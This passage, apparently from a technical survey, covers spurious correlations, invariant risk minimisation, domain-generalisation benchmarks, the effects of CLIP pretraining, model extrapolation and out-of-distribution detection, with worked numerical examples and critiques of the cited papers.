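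Garg and colleagues report that their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. ExMap, an earlier method that doesn't use group labels, groups images by which regions most influence the prediction. It reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. On handwritten digits with one digit made rare, Garg and colleagues' method did no better than ERM. The Waterbirds validation set was balanced, which made tuning easier.

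The method fails if the minority is easy to learn, because its examples then enter the easy branch. It can also fail when classes are severely imbalanced, because a small error rate in a very large class can fill a hard branch with majority examples.

### Using memorisation to rebalance the data

Fazla and Hashemi also avoid group labels, but they choose a small training set and then train on it with ordinary ERM. Scores of how hard an image is usually combine the difficulty of the object with that of its background, so a common bird can look hard only because its background is unusual. They train two models to separate these two sources of difficulty.

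The first model learns the spurious feature. After each epoch, it weights each example by $e^{-\ell_i/\text{median}}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and the median is over all examples. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05, so training concentrates on examples whose loss is already low.

During training, the second model adds the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to its own logits, just as balanced softmax adds the logarithm of class frequencies. If the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for a bird over water and 0.05 for a bird over land, and the second model's logits start at zero, then a waterbird over water raises the waterbird logit with a gradient of size 0.05, and a waterbird over land raises it with a gradient of size 0.95. The second model therefore learns mainly what the background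 does not explain.

Fazla and Hashemi add up each image's loss over training to get one difficulty score for its spurious feature and another for its core feature. The sum estimates how much a network must memorise the image, and takes little compute to calculate. They use both scores to select images with and without the spurious correlation. Training with ERM on the selected 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than training with it on the full dataset. The choice of data can therefore matter more than its quantity, but wrong labels could again distort the scores.

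### Are these biases equivalent?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, proposes that class imbalance, unfairness to a protected group and spurious correlations can have the same effect on a model. If so, engineers could use a remedy for one of them on the others. The proposal measures bias as

$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat Y; A \mid Y)$$

Bias here is the conditional mutual information between the prediction $\hat Y$ and the attribute $A$, given the true label $Y$. It is zero when the attribute gives no information about the prediction beyond what the label gives. By the main theorem, a model with similar bias on two problems whose inputs overlap enough must also have similar worst-group accuracy on both. The difference in accuracy should be at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in bias and $\eta$ is the overlap.

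A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the input is a single sign that matches the label 90% of the time in one problem and 60% of the time in another, regardless of the attribute. A model that repeats the sign has zero bias on both problems, so the theorem requires equal worst-group accuracy, but the accuracies are 90% and 60%. The overlap is 0.7, well above the 0.2 that Mehta gives as a typical minimum. The bias measure detects differences between groups but not errors that all groups share. The proof also uses Fano's inequality as an upper limit on error, when it gives a lower limit.

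Mehta also derives a formula that converts a spurious correlation of strength $\alpha$ to an imbalance ratio of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ when the classes are balanced. For a dataset like Waterbirds but with equal classes, $\alpha$ is $0.95-0.05=0.9$ and the ratio is 19 to 1. This is just the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds among that dataset's images with water, so it does not show that a 19-to-1 class imbalance in another dataset would do the same harm.

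The experiments do not support the claim either. Mehta counts two problems as equivalent if their worst-group accuracies differ by at most 3 points, yet three of the six pairs reported as agreeing differ by 3.7, 5.1 and 5.8 points. The pair that differs by 3.7 points is CelebA and a census dataset, whose ERM results elsewhere in the paper are 24 points apart. Group DRO and last-layer retraining reach only 73.8% and 75.2% on Waterbirds, far below the original results.

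Yang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on whether a remedy for one problem also works for others. Balancing the classifier helped with both spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not with rare or unseen attributes.

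## Training on several environments to find features that stay reliable

No method in Yang and colleagues' comparison beat ERM when the test data contained attributes that never appeared in training. Researchers in domain generalisation study this problem by training a model on data from several environments (also called domains), such as different hospitals or cameras, and testing it on an environment that contributed no training data. The engineer only has to record where each example came from, which is usually easier than labelling every spurious attribute.

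A feature that has the same relation to the label in every training environment should be more likely to keep that relation in a new one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between pasture and cows varies and may not hold on a beach, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

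They also give a regression example. Let $x_1$ be a cause of $y$, and $x_2$ an effect of it:

$$x_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + \text{noise}(1)$$

The brackets give the variance of each noise term. The best linear prediction of $y$ from both inputs has weights $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_2$. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2=10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2=20$. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on $x_2$, and its predictions become very inaccurate if something other than $y$ changes $x_2$. A regression on $x_1$ alone gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 in every environment.

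### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns inputs into features, and a classifier $w$ on top. The classifier must be the best possible one for those features in every training environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

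A representation that includes the pasture violates the constraint, because the best weight on pasture differs between the two countries.

Checking the constraint exactly would require training a new classifier for each environment after every change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let $\Phi$ produce the final score, multiply that score by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and measure whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in each environment:

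$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ L_e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\|\nabla_{w}\, L_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2_{\,w=1} \Big]$$

The coloured digits from the section on easy features come from the same paper. The two training environments differ only in how often the colour matches the label.

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 75% |
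| Test | 10% | 75% |

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two numbers, its shape $s$ and its colour $c$, each $+1$ or $-1$. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the gradient in the penalty is the average of $f^2 - fy$. For the predictor $f=0.5s$, this is $0.25-0.25=0$ in every environment. For $f=0.7c$, it is $0.49-0.42=0.07$ in the first training environment and $0.49-0.56=-0.07$ in the second, and no single nonzero weight on colour makes it zero in both.

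The penalty needs a large weight $\lambda$ to make the objective lower for the shape predictor than for the colour predictor. The colour predictor's losses in the two training environments add up to 0.51 and its squared gradients to only 0.0098, while the shape predictor's losses add up to 0.75. The colour predictor therefore has the lower objective unless $\lambda$ is above about 24.

In the experiment with real images, ERM classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test set, so IRM had removed most of the dependence on colour.

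### What a few environments cannot reveal

A combination of spurious features can look reliable when each one alone does not. Suppose background and lighting both predict the label, with equal noise. Their strengths are 1 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.5 and 1 in another. Their sum has a strength of 1.5 in both environments, so it passes IRM's test, but it fails wherever both correlations reverse. A third environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is unreliable, because its strength there would be 2.

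*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for linear models with unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features. Photographs may have thousands of such dimensions, while most datasets have only a few environments.

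A further problem is that the penalty constrains a flexible model only where there are training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves like the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments. On environments sufficiently far from these, it behaves like ERM, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse.

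The practical penalty is also weaker than the original constraint, because it only checks whether rescaling the whole score would help. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this weakness in a version of the two-number problem where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. One mixture of shape and colour has zero penalty in both environments. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this mixture has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact form of IRM. All three still predict the same classes, so their losses differ because of their confidence, not their accuracy.

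These results assume exact averages. With finite samples, even an invariant predictor shows small differences between environments. A large network can also make the penalty uninformative by fitting every training example, as Wald and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

### Other ways to use several environments

**Aligning feature distributions** means training a network so that its features have similar distributions in every environment. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains a second network to identify the environment from the features, and trains the first network to prevent this. Alignment can remove useful features. If 10% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another have a disease, a feature that identifies the disease perfectly must have different distributions at the two hospitals. Matching the distributions within each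 class avoids this problem, but can still remove useful features if the disease itself looks different in the two populations.

**Matching gradients** assumes that an update that helps in every environment probably strengthens a feature they share. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) compute each weight's gradient separately in each environment and compare the signs. They keep weights whose gradients agree and tend to remove those whose gradients conflict. They report that networks with 40% of their weights removed did better on new environments than full networks, and that networks with 80% removed kept over 98% of the full networks' accuracy. Agreement in sign is a weak test early in training. On the coloured digits, a linear model that starts at zero gets gradients of $-0.6$ and $-0.8$ on its colour weight, so both environments increase it. If colour is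 the only input, the signs differ only when the weight is between 0.6 and 0.8.

**Seeking flat minima and averaging weights** does not require environment labels. A flat minimum is a region where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and averaging the parameters from many training steps tends to lead there. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use an earlier formula for the expected error of an average of $M$ models:

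$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + \text{locality}$$

The locality term grows with the distance between the models' parameters. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.3, averaging ten models reduces the sum of the variance and covariance terms from 1 to 0.37. Averaging doesn't change the bias, so it cannot correct the error from a spurious feature that all the models use in the same way.

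### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, each tested with its own datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test covering nine methods, including ERM, and seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

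The table shows percent accuracy on held-out environments. For the first and last columns, settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. For the middle column, they were chosen using the test environment, which is impossible in real use.

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the test environment | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
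| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, applied to environments | 52.0 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 58.3 | 66.4 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, no method beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one percentage point. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lost its advantage even on the dataset made to demonstrate it. In that dataset, colour predicts the labels of held-out images from the training environments better than shape does, so the usual practice of choosing settings by accuracy on those images rejects the settings that make IRM ignore colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

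ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning, varied cropping and colouring of the training images and, for one dataset, more training data. They do not rule out that other methods could improve on ERM.

Later work raised the baseline again. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the ordinary loss but trained for longer, started from better pretrained weights, trained the new last layer before the rest, and averaged the weights over training. They also retrained on the validation data once they had fixed the length of training. These are average accuracies on five of the DomainBed datasets with ResNet-50:

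| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DANN | 62.6 |
| ERM | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| SWAD (flat minima) | 66.9 |
| DiWA (averages separately trained networks) | 68.0 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ with DiWA | 69.3 |

With a vision transformer, ERM++ raised the average from 61.1% to 78.6%, matching a method that updates the model on test data. This shows that better training can gain more than the penalties that use environment labels, since CORAL gained only 0.3 points over ERM. It is not evidence against weight-averaging methods, because ERM++ itself includes weight averaging.

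### Why ERM is hard to beat

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain the result in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. In most image benchmarks, the style changes between environments but the right answer for a given image does not, so a single classifier can be the best one everywhere. ERM on the pooled data already optimises for that classifier, and knowing the environment cannot lower the best achievable error. The coloured digits are the exception in DomainBed, because the best prediction for a red 3 depends on the environment.

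This argument applies to the best classifier achievable with unlimited data. A network trained on limited data can still learn a spurious feature, so the theory does not prove that ERM is the best method in practice.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a complementary explanation: a penalty for invariance can raise the training error and so lower accuracy on both old and new environments. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss. This restriction would leave little room for improvement on the coloured digits, where ignoring colour increases training error.

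ERM does fall short when the right answer for the same input differs between environments, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift. Their remedy is to give the classifier a description of the environment, such as the age and background of the person who labelled a sentence. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given the input and the description. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input lead to different best predictions. The description then lowers the best achievable error by at least

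$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

Suppose two equally common kinds of annotator disagree on 40% of sentences, and each gives its preferred label 90% of the time. Then $\gamma=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.4\times0.5=0.2$, so the guaranteed gain is 8 percentage points. The actual gain is 16 points, because on the disputed sentences a classifier is wrong 50% of the time without the description and 10% of the time with it.

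On a sentiment dataset with about 40% disagreement, adding annotator profiles raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM, CORAL and group DRO did no better than ERM. This gain is surprisingly large for demographic details and may mean that many profiles identify individual annotators. On Amazon reviews, where the description was a sample of the reviewer's other texts, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, the largest CLIP network reached 98.6% with or without a description of the image style.

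### Where specialised methods do better

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares ERM with eight specialised methods, using 7,402 networks trained on 95 tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on several environments. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test environment itself.

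| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal and stress that no method is best on every task. MBCD, for example, did best on kitchen actions with video and sound but worst on motor faults. The third column also overstates what an engineer would gain, because it shows the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known.

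But their results favour ERM less than that summary suggests. With several training environments, three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input type. Parts of these methods balance the different inputs or train the network to predict one input from another, so the gains may not come from invariance. The gap to the last column is still large, especially on motor faults.

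### Pretraining on web-scale data

Engineers can start from a model already trained on a very wide range of environments, instead of looking for features that stay reliable when the environment changes. CLIP, for example, was trained to match hundreds of millions of images from the web with their captions. It recognises sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. Researchers often took this as evidence that CLIP generalises to new kinds of image.

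Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether such images were new to CLIP. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP from scratch on collections of 57 million images and removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

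| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. The last row shows that leaving out ambiguous images did not cause this loss, since that collection also omits them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP remained robust. But the data still contained about 11 million renditions, so CLIP had seen the style of the test images, though not the images themselves.

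Some ability does transfer, since models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But the relative loss was similar from 4 million to 57 million training images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not remove it. These experiments cover only one kind of shift, and today's models train on far more data, so the result may not hold for them.

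Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, reply that having similar images in the pretraining data is not enough. They fine-tuned CLIP-type models on some environments and tested them on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the model had matched the image with the text of its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for some poorly matched images and almost perfect for well-matched ones.

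They split the DomainBed datasets on this basis. Every method did poorly on the badly matched images, and recent methods did no better than older ones. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test environment. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add little beyond pretraining that carries over to new environments. However, the matching score depends on each image's assigned label, so a low score can also indicate a labelling mistake, and such mistakes would exaggerate the pattern.

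The two studies are compatible. Renditions in the pretraining data give a model the chance to learn them, and the matching score measures how well it learned them. Broad pretraining is still useful when it covers the conditions of use, but a high score on sketches is weak evidence of how a model will perform on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner.

Fine-tuning can also destroy some of this benefit. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the existing methods they tried, including weight averaging, did better on those images than CLIP without fine-tuning. Comparisons of methods for new environments should therefore include the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

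## What models predict on inputs unlike their training data

Broad pretraining makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, but a model in use will still meet some, and a low training loss says very little about how it will treat them. A standard guarantee shows why. Suppose a rule takes $k$ bits to write down and classifies all $n$ training examples correctly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

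$$\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and $\delta=1\%$, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.7%. This bound holds for every such rule that fits the data, so two of them can both satisfy it and still disagree on every input that the training distribution never produces.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. The training set contains all 31 binary strings of up to four digits, including the empty one, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings fits the training set and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two blocks, so a learner with a simplicity bias may choose it. It then rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies. Accuracy on all 64 six-digit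 strings would hardly reveal this error, because only 000111 qualifies and the short rule correctly rejects the other 63.

They also trained small transformers on arithmetic expressions whose answer is a single digit. One model wrote all its working in one long sequence, while another solved each subproblem in a fresh sequence that hid the rest. The training sequences had at most 595 tokens. On the longest lengths seen in training, both models were right 99.6% of the time. On sequences 25% to 50% longer than the limit, the first model's accuracy was 24.5%, and beyond twice the limit it was about 10%, no better than guessing. The second model's accuracy was still 76.4% beyond five times the limit.

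The first model's errors can follow a consistent rule. In a separate test, a number earlier in the sequence always equalled the answer during training. When Yang and colleagues broke that link, the model gave the earlier number as its answer 92.7% of the time. Hiding the irrelevant parts of the sequence prevents this, but requires knowing which parts are irrelevant, as the researchers did.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

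A network with ReLU activations divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and each logit is a linear function of the input within a region. If an input $\mathbf{x}$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{x} + a_k$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. The gap between two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax function turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same $\mathbf{v}_k$ in a region.

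Take a network with one input $x$ and two classes, trained on values between $-1$ and 1. Let the second class have a logit of 0 and the first a logit of $2\max(0,x)$. The probability of the first class is 0.88 at $x=1$, 0.98 at $x=2$ and within two billionths of 1 at $x=10$. Now change the first logit to

$$2\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$$

The two networks are identical on the training range, so they fit the training data equally well, but the second network's probability stays at 0.88 however large $x$ becomes. The second network falls under the theorem's exception because both of its logits are constant beyond $x = 1$. Hein and colleagues consider this exception very unlikely in a normally trained network.

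Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to calibrate probabilities, only delays the growth in confidence. Radial basis function networks avoid this growth because their outputs shrink as the distance to the training examples increases, so they give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a photograph cannot be scaled up without limit. Image networks can still be confident about noise, so Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the highest class probability the network gave to any image close to the noise images. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, while test error on the original task stayed about the same.

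### Drift towards the training class frequencies

On real data, networks often become less confident as inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions tend to drift towards a constant, which is close to the best prediction for a model that ignores its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f, y_i)$$

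For cross-entropy, this constant is the list of class frequencies in the training set.

The experiments covered image and text networks, three loss functions and eight datasets. A small model, trained to tell each new dataset apart from the training data, measured how unfamiliar that dataset was. The more easily this model told them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. Adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause errors, were an exception.

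Each layer computes $W\phi(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}$, where $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ is the output of the previous layer. After training, $W$ responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less along these directions, so $W\phi(\mathbf{x})$ shrinks from layer to layer until the constants $\mathbf{b}$ determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues computed a network's output from the constants of its last layers alone, the result was close to $f^*$.

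This does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because that theorem makes an input arbitrarily large, while Kang and colleagues' theory limits the size of inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) suggests distinguishing cases by the network's architecture instead. Regression networks without normalisation layers can produce outputs of any size, and these can diverge. Networks with a softmax output or normalisation layers can settle near the constant. A softmax probability can still approach 1, so a softmax output alone does not prevent overconfidence. The paper also warns that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an absurd value, because people are less likely to suspect it.

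Class imbalance makes the drift toward a constant prediction harder to notice. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction gives each class 10%, which correctly signals uncertainty. With two classes split 99 to 1, it gives the majority class 99%, so the prediction looks confident even though the input has barely affected it. Subtracting the log class frequencies from the logits would change that prediction to 50% for each class.

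The constant may not always match the class frequencies. In the theory, a deep network's final constant depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary, so it matches the class frequencies only if those examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set, which may not hold when the classes are imbalanced.

Kang and colleagues use the drift to make a model decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs. They train it to predict the reward for each action, which is 1 for naming the right class, $-4$ for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equal classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1\times1 - 0.9\times4 = -3.5$, so a model whose predictions drift towards these averages declines to answer. In their tests, models declined more often as inputs became less familiar. With two classes split 99 to 1, however, the average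 reward for naming the majority class is $0.99 - 0.04 = 0.95$, so the model would name the majority class. The rewards would have to be rebalanced for the method to work there.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

If researchers train many models on one dataset and test them on another, the models with higher ordinary test accuracy often have higher OOD accuracy too. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, take a definition from Miller and colleagues (2021), under which all models approximately satisfy

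$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $a=2$, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy has 74% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has 79%. The line therefore allows a large drop in accuracy. It means only that the ranking of models carries over.

The ranking of models by accuracy can reverse when a spurious feature's relation to the label changes, because models that rely more on the feature do better on ordinary tests and worse on inputs where the relation has changed. Average accuracy over all the new inputs can hide this reversal. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on an ordinary test. On 77% of the new images, A is right 70% of the time and B 72%. On the other 23%, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. Overall, A is right 75% of the time and B 69%, although A is less accurate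 on most of the images.

To find such subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset, recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly, and chose the examples that minimized the correlation between ordinary and OOD accuracy. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
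|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife from a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and $-0.60$ on the subset.

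A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with others. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. It is less clear what the selected subsets have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a certain label for pleural conditions, compared with 61% of all images, a difference that would hardly let a hospital identify the affected patients in advance. The published abstract also makes a more careful claim than an earlier version, saying that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging rather than "is often".

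Label noise can also break the usual relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, because memorised noise that is harmless on ordinary data (benign overfitting) can become harmful after a shift. Suppose model A separates the classes slightly better than model B but has also memorised noise. A's score for the correct class averages 2.2, with a standard deviation of 1 from natural variation and an independent 0.3 from the memorised noise. B's score averages 2, with only the natural variation. If the scores are normally distributed and a positive score counts as correct, A is 98.2% accurate on ordinary data and B is 97.7% accurate. If a shift makes the standard deviation from memorised noise ten times as large, A's accuracy falls to 75.7% and B's stays at 97.7%.

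A line can also appear when the two accuracies have no useful relation. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from census data whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. When they converted each record into text and used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, many of the resulting classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. Classifiers that always predict the same class have the same pair of accuracies, so they share one point on the plot. If the working models form a separate cluster, the two clusters can produce a strong correlation even when there is none among the working models. Plotting balanced accuracy reveals the problem, because any classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% on both axes.

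### Better accuracy with a worse loss

Accuracy and average loss can rank models differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and also tested each one on strings of 128 digits. On strings of the lengths used in training, accuracy and log-perplexity (the average loss) had a correlation of $-0.94$, so a lower loss went with higher accuracy. On the 128-digit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

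Confidence explains how this can happen. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of $c$ every time and is right with frequency $a$, its average loss on a two-class task is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 60% of the time with $c=0.6$ has a loss of 0.67. A model that is right 80% of the time with $c=0.99$ has a loss of 0.93, because each confident mistake has a loss of 4.6. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of nearly 86% to match the first model's loss. A high loss is still a useful sign that the probabilities are unreliable, but accuracy is the better measure for choosing checkpoints when the goal is correct answers. The experiment covers one small model on one artificial task, so it does not show how often the two measures conflict elsewhere.

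Averaging the loss over a long output can hide an error. If a model copies 1,000 digits and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 at one position, that mistake adds only 0.0046 to the average loss, yet the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model confidently copies one sequence at every length, it copies some other long sequences wrongly with almost the same average loss.

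### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum class probability,

$$\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

with an alarm when it is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a threshold of this kind, used after training a network to be less confident on noise. Kang and colleagues' drift explains why the score often works: if classes are balanced, predictions on unfamiliar inputs become more even.

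A detector that flags inputs with a low maximum predicted probability can fail badly when classes are imbalanced. If the classes are split 99 to 1 and the model predicts those frequencies on an unfamiliar input, the maximum probability is 0.99. A minority example near the decision boundary might get only 0.6, so the detector would flag the minority example and let the unfamiliar input pass.

The energy score also uses the overall size of the logits:

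$$E(\mathbf{x}) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 10 and 8 give a maximum probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The first pair has an energy of $-10.1$ and the second has an energy of $-2.1$. The detector flags inputs with high energy, so it can flag the second input if familiar inputs usually have large logits. Like the maximum probability, it fails when an unfamiliar input produces a very large logit, as in the ReLU example.

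A third score measures distance in the network's feature space. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the features of an input, $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ the average features of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of features within classes. The squared distance to the nearest class is

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \min_k\,(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_k)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the score where the standard deviation is 1, and 100 where it is 0.1. The score requires a reliable average for each class, and a handful of examples from a rare class is too few to estimate one. The score also depends on what the network has learned. If a Waterbirds classifier represents only the background, a boat on a lake has nearly the same features as a waterbird on a lake, so its score will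 be small.

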